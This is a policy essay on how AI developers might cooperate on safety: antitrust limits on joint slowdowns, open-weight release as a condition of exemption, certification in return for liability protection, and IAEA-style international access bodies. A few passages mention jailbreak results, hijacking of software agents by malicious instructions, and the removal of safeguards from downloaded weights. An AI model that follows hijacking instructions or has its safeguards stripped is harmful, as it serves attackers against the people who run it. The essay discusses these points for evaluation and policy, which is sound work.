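Some AI developers already cooperate on safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later, and in 2025 the members agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. In September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google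 On AI Safety*.

A more ambitious aim is for developers to slow down together. A developer that delays a model for three months of extra tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, so each would prefer to wait only if the others do. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for an exemption from American antitrust law so that rival developers could discuss joint limits on the pace of development (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

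### What competition law forbids

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds of agreement, such as those among rivals to fix prices or limit output, regardless of the companies' intentions. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, warns that a joint slowdown could look like an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. A company that loses a private antitrust case normally pays three times the damage it caused.

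Officials have some reason to be suspicious when rivals say they are cooperating for the public good. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay them. The companies had agreed to share their patents, but the government said they had also agreed not to compete in developing the equipment or fitting it to cars. The carmakers settled without a trial.

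Sharing technical warnings is much less risky. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that well-designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to break antitrust law, since companies can describe an attack without discussing prices or business plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers this a useful model for AI, but notes that it doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate on capabilities or release dates.

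Current and former officials mostly doubt that developers need an exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that their request sounded like "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect their business from competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a concern. A company can also ask the department whether it would sue over a planned collaboration. Lehane said that OpenAI didn't need a waiver for its current talks.

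Company lawyers are more cautious. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reports that the law is too unclear for them to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies directly. Start-ups find the necessary legal reviews even harder to manage. The US government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection but not immunity. Courts have to weigh a venture's benefits, and companies that register the venture pay only actual damages if they lose an antitrust suit.

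New guidelines would probably be enough for sharing warnings. They couldn't make a joint slowdown legally safe, because they don't bind the courts or stop customers and competitors from suing. Congress could pass an exemption, or the government could set the pace itself, so that the companies wouldn't need to agree on anything. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill, would let CAISI order developers to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

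### When a group controls what its rivals need

Twenty-four railway lines once met at St Louis, where trains had to cross the Mississippi. A group that grew to 14 railroads acquired both railway bridges, the main ferry company and the tracks connecting them. Another railroad could join only if every member agreed. In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912), the Supreme Court held that this arrangement violated the Sherman Act, because railroads had no practical way through the city without the group's facilities.

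The Court let the group stay together because a single terminal system could serve everybody well. But it ordered the owners to admit any other railroad as a joint owner on just and reasonable terms, with the same benefits and burdens. They also had to serve railroads that preferred not to join, at a cost as close as possible to what the owners paid. If the owners failed to reorganise in this way, the courts would dissolve the group.

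*Associated Press v. United States* (1945) concerned the Associated Press, a news agency owned by more than 1,200 newspapers. Members could not sell its news to non-members. A newspaper could join easily if it competed with no member, but a member could require a competitor to pay a large fee and win a majority vote of the membership. The Supreme Court held that these rules were illegal even though newspapers could buy news from other agencies. The Associated Press could still choose its members, but its rules had to state that it would not consider whether an applicant competed with an existing member.

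A rule like the one in *Associated Press* comes close to impartial access. If several AI developers ran a shared database of attacks on their models and a start-up asked to join, the developers could refuse because its poor security might let thieves steal the database, but not because it undercuts their prices.

A group can also exclude rivals through the safety rules. In 1980 makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited about 230 people to join the association that writes the main American electrical code, so that they could vote against plastic pipes. The steel side won by four votes. A plastic pipe maker sued one of the steel companies, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to exempt that company from antitrust liability. Frontier developers who write a common safety test could do something similar more quietly, for example by requiring a security audit that only companies of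 their size can afford.

Courts have become more reluctant to make a single company deal with others. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the owner of three ski mountains stopped selling a joint ticket with the owner of a fourth, and refused to sell that competitor lift tickets even at full price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company. But in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), it described *Aspen* as at or near the outer limit of antitrust liability, and held that a telephone company had no antitrust duty to share its network properly with rivals. The Court worried that forced sharing would discourage investment and require judges to set prices and terms.

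Anthropic can decide alone who gets its best model with little antitrust risk, but it would have to be more careful if it decided jointly with OpenAI and Google. Project Glasswing falls between these two cases, because one company chose the members but many of them compete with one another.

The law on groups gives refused applicants limited help. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a buying cooperative had expelled a shop without a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the lack of a hearing didn't alone make the expulsion illegal, and that courts should generally ask first whether the group had market power or controlled something its competitors needed. A hospital would also have to show that its exclusion harmed competition, which is harder than showing harm to itself. Lawsuits are also slow. The government sued the Associated Press in 1942 and won in the Supreme Court almost three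 years later. A defender would lose its head start on attackers well before a case that long ended. If a law allows AI developers to cooperate, it should state the duty to admit outsiders from the start.

### An exemption in return for open models

In October 2026, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer of the free-market Manhattan Institute proposed a different condition in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. Developers would be protected from antitrust liability to cooperate on safety and on preventing theft and distillation. A developer that claimed this protection would have to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after each version had passed an independent risk evaluation.

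The three want American models to compete better with Chinese ones, which made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American models. Chinese models are cheap, partly because any company with servers can host them. American developers release open models irregularly, so a business can't plan around the next one.

The trade is voluntary, so it depends on how much developers want the protection. Officials say genuine cooperation on safety is already legal, and OpenAI says it needs no waiver for its talks. A developer might therefore keep its weights and rely on ordinary law. The protection would be more valuable to developers if it covered joint limits on the pace of development, but then it would allow the kind of agreement that worries the FTC most.

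The released models also have to be good enough for people to choose them over Chinese ones. Suppose a developer releases an open model every six months, each time six months after the original. Its newest open model would be six months behind its best work on the day of release and twelve months behind just before the next release. The best open models trail the frontier by only about three or four months, according to Raschka's and Epoch's figures. To stay within four months, the developer could release a two-month-old model every two months, but independent evaluators might need one month of that two-month delay for their tests. Some businesses would accept an older model that was reliable and came from a supplier they trusted, so the American model doesn't have to lead on every benchmark.

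The schedule could also conflict with the evaluation. If a developer keeps its protection when its model fails, a developer that dislikes giving away its weights will have a reason to fail. If the developer loses its protection, the evaluator will come under pressure to pass the model. A sensible compromise would be for the developer to substitute an older or weaker model within a fixed time.

Gupta and colleagues also want to avoid threatening the developers' intellectual property. Competitors can study published weights and build on them, so a developer will want to release an older model, while its users will want a newer one. Gupta and colleagues accept that few models are strong enough, safe enough and commercially acceptable to developers.

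### Whether an open model can be useful and safe

Whether such models exist depends partly on what evaluators compare them with. GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, can already turn Firefox patches into working attacks. An American model with the same ability would look dangerous on its own but would add little to what criminals already have. If evaluators judge only the added risk, American developers could publish models as dangerous as any that Chinese companies had already published, and the most careless company in the world would set the standard. But evaluators who judge each model on its own might fail every model that could compete with GLM-5.3.

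Evaluators shouldn't treat all skills alike, since developers can weaken a model in virology without making it worse at accounting. Developers can leave the most dangerous biological data out of training, as those of Evo 2 did, although others may train the model on it later. Hacking is harder to separate from useful skills, because a model that understands code well enough to repair it can usually find ways to break it. Before testing the model, evaluators would have to retrain it to remove its safeguards, as a criminal would.

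Gupta and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation in which CAISI used common jailbreaks on several models. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. This result is little help in judging whether publishing an American model would be safe, since anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards. CAISI's findings on hijacking, in which an outsider tricks a software agent into following malicious instructions, are more useful. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times more likely to be hijacked, while OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. A clinic that runs an agent on its own computers would not want to remove these defences, so a well-made open model would be safer for it.

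A model that is several months old, weak in virology and hard to hijack could therefore be useful without adding much danger. It could summarise a clinic's patient records without sending them to anyone. It would be less helpful for finding flaws before attackers do, because attackers could download it the same day.

The paper *Position* (2025) argues for requiring frontier developers to release small "analog" models instead. These should be easier to publish safely, and researchers could study them on ordinary equipment, but few businesses would give up a leading Chinese model for one.

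The trade also leaves other open models untested. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can both let everybody publish any open model and deal with catastrophic risks. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests requiring all models, open or closed, to pass safety tests before entering the American market. This would treat developers more equally, and American hospitals would probably obey, but a criminal could still download a model that failed the tests from a foreign website.

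The trade is an oddly indirect remedy for exclusion. Open weights are available to everyone equally, but a start-up that the big developers exclude from their warnings about new attacks needs those warnings, and last year's model can't replace them. Congress could require the developers both to release models and to admit any company that meets published security rules.

### The bills in Congress

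No such antitrust exemption had become law by early December 2026. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had proposed a narrow one that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* relays a Bloomberg report that lawmakers had added the proposal to the annual defence bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) also reports that senators had secured its inclusion in the bill earlier in the year.

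Congress was still arguing over the contents of the defence bill at the beginning of December, and it is unclear whether the bill still included the exemption. Published descriptions of the exemption mention no duty to release models or admit smaller companies. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the AI companies had also asked for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Democrats take control of Congress in January and many want stricter rules, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that they will struggle, partly because President Trump dislikes anything that could hold the industry back.

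### Certification in return for protection from lawsuits

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the American policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a different reward for developers that accept oversight. The government would authorise private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. If customers misused a certified developer's models, the developer would be protected from tort claims, which are private lawsuits for harm. For example, if a criminal used a certified developer's model to shut down a hospital's network, the hospital could sue the criminal but not the developer.

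Developers could choose whether to take part. The certificate would cover a whole company because models change too often to certify each version. Ball suggests that a governance system should encourage developers to monitor for illicit requests, research ways to control their models, and submit the models for government tests before release. He wants several certifiers to compete on cost and methods, since he expects a single government regulator to adapt too slowly. Developers could also share safety information through a certifier, which would carry less antitrust risk than talking directly.

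The scheme appeals more to developers the more often courts would otherwise hold them responsible. Suppose a developer expects a 1% chance each year of losing a $2 billion lawsuit over misuse. Protection would be worth about $20 million a year, and the developer would join if certification cost less. If courts rarely blamed developers for their customers' crimes and the chance was 0.05%, protection would be worth only $1 million. The scheme therefore attracts developers most where victims would otherwise have the best chance of compensation, and so have the most to lose.

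Competition among certifiers could reward leniency, as it might among hospital accreditors. Ball includes safeguards against a "race to the bottom" and has the government oversee the certifiers, so much depends on whether officials are willing to remove a popular but careless one. He also admits that it is unclear how to handle open-weight models. At the time, he thought their benefits probably outweighed the extra risk, but said this could change.

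Ball's scheme is still a proposal. Later in 2025 he proposed a more modest federal law in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. This law would rely on ordinary liability and require developers to disclose how they handle risks. Two bills in Congress, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act, would also use independent organisations to check developers. But both would let the government block dangerous models, as Hashim and colleagues explain, so developers would have much less choice than under Ball's scheme. Neither bill had become law by early December.

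### Adding a duty of impartial access

Ball's certificates cover safety, but a certifier could also check how a developer chooses its users. Before certifying a developer, it could require the company to publish what applicants must show, apply the same test to all of them, give reasons for refusals and pay for an outside reviewer to hear appeals. It could also examine a sample of refused applications each year. These requirements would apply only to capabilities that the developer restricts, since anyone can already buy the rest.

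Developers would find this duty easier to accept if the law protected those that followed the approved checks from lawsuits over their users' crimes. A developer that might have to pay for those crimes has a good reason to refuse a small, unfamiliar security firm and admit a bank it has worked with for years. But protected developers might check applicants less carefully, so the certifier would have to test their checks, perhaps by sending in fake applications.

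Many bodies that set technical standards, such as those for wifi and video, already have a rule of this type. They require companies with patents essential to a standard to license them to everyone on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Without the rule, a group of companies could agree on a standard and then refuse to let a newcomer make compatible products. But people disagree about what "reasonable" means. In one patent dispute, Motorola asked Microsoft for 2.25% of the price of products such as the Xbox, and in 2013 an American judge set rates of a few cents or less per unit. A duty of impartial access would likewise need somebody with the authority to decide what counts as a fair test or price.

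There is also some political interest in attaching broader conditions to AI companies' permission to operate. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed federal charters, modelled on those of national banks, that would ban exclusive bundling deals and put public-interest representatives on companies' boards. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the proposal is a framework rather than an introduced bill. The proposal doesn't appear to require companies to admit users impartially, but such a requirement would fit it well.

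The main weakness of these certificates is that developers could decline them. A company that valued its freedom to choose customers more than protection from lawsuits would stay out, and competing certifiers might offer weaker access rules to attract it. The government could set minimum access rules for every certifier, as it does when private accreditors inspect hospitals for Medicare. It could also require impartial access from developers that cooperate under an antitrust exemption, because they could act together to exclude people.

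### International proposals

American certificates and exemptions would do little to give a hospital in Ghana access to advanced AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) outlines four possible international bodies, one of which, the Frontier AI Collaborative, is meant to spread access. In this partnership, governments and companies would develop or acquire advanced AI and distribute it to countries that lack it. The paper compares the Collaborative to the vaccine alliance Gavi and to bodies that hold dangerous technology in common. Several of the co-authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which could have become suppliers to such a body.

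Ho and colleagues doubt that the Collaborative could do all this. Its most useful systems might be dual-use, so it might not be able to distribute them widely. Poorer countries may also lack the internet connections, computers and trained people to benefit from them. Managed access could reduce the danger from dual-use systems, but identity checks and secure connections would put more demands on the countries with the fewest resources. The Collaborative would have to pay for these checks and connections as well as for the AI.

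*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a consortium of developers and outside evaluators that would coordinate tests for large-scale risks. It could reduce duplicated work and make it harder for a developer to choose a lenient evaluator. But developers would belong to the body that organises tests of their own models and their competitors', so they could take over a vote as the steel companies did. Outsiders would need enough votes to stop the developers from setting a test that only they could pass.

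In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes basing international cooperation on access to advanced chips. A new International AI Agency would share the benefits of AI and check that countries regulate its development properly. Under a separate agreement, countries without a certified system of regulation couldn't import the best chips. Many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas export-controlled nuclear goods have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. A small number of suppliers is easier to monitor than a large one, but the plan would be less persuasive if developers learned to train leading models with far fewer chips.

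Belfield also proposes that the United States, its allies and AI companies form a partnership to train the most advanced models at highly secure facilities. He thinks this would be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to large companies or one country. If allies could vote on who used the models, the partnership might also prevent another cut-off like the one in June 2026. But membership would depend on being an American ally, so it would not be impartial towards anyone else. A Ghanaian hospital, for example, could be excluded even if its security were excellent. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the final phase, but a rule for users in neutral countries would need to come much sooner.

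None of these four bodies exists. Governments have set up a network of AI testing institutes, but the network doesn't distribute AI or decide who may use it. Belfield sees the network as a starting point for his agency, and he expects building the new institutions could take years or decades.

### Peaceful technology in return for inspection

Belfield borrows from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), as do Ho and colleagues. The IAEA, which began work in 1957, helps countries use nuclear technology for purposes such as electricity, cancer treatment and pest control. In return, the countries let its inspectors check that they aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Under its statute, the agency must consider the special needs of poorer regions and can't place political conditions on its help that conflict with the statute. These rules come close to combining impartial and equitable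 access.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, extended the bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections of all their nuclear material. Countries with the technology promised to share its peaceful uses. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their weapons, and they accept inspections only voluntarily. They also promised to negotiate towards disarmament, and many other countries resent how little they have done. An AI agency would cause similar resentment if it inspected hospitals in Kenya but not the companies in California that build the models.

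Sharing nuclear technology has sometimes gone badly. In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Supplier countries responded by forming a group to coordinate their export rules, and some developing countries complained that these rules broke the promise to share. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites. After discovering the programme in 1991, the IAEA sought wider powers to look for undeclared work, but countries can choose whether to accept them.

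Researchers disagree about how often civilian nuclear assistance leads to nuclear weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries that received such assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. In 2017 Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to acquire weapons, partly because the programmes attracted attention and made sanctions more costly. The two studies measure different things, and some countries may seek civilian assistance because they already want a weapon. Still, the evidence suggests that both the form of the assistance and the recipient's motives matter.

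An agency that hosted an AI model could watch its use and withdraw it at once, which is an advantage over nuclear technology. Canada couldn't take back its reactor, and a nuclear inspector may visit a site only a few times a year. An agency that gave countries copies of the weights would be in a worse position than Canada was, because countries could copy the weights much faster than they could copy a reactor.

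The IAEA's fuel bank may be the closest existing model for an AI access body. It is a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan that opened in 2019. NTI, which published the framework for biological tools, offered $50 million to help start it. A country can buy fuel at the market price if its normal supply fails, it can't get fuel elsewhere, and it has a clean inspection record. It doesn't have to be an ally of any supplier. The uranium is enriched enough for power stations but not for a bomb.

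Several governments could fund a similar reserve of hosted AI for hospitals and utilities that lost access to their usual provider for political reasons. They would need to keep it on servers that no single government could shut down. The United States would probably not let its newest models leave the country on these terms, but it might allow a model that was six months old. A Danish electricity company could then keep an American model in its defences with less fear of being cut off, though it would have to use the older version until its access returned.
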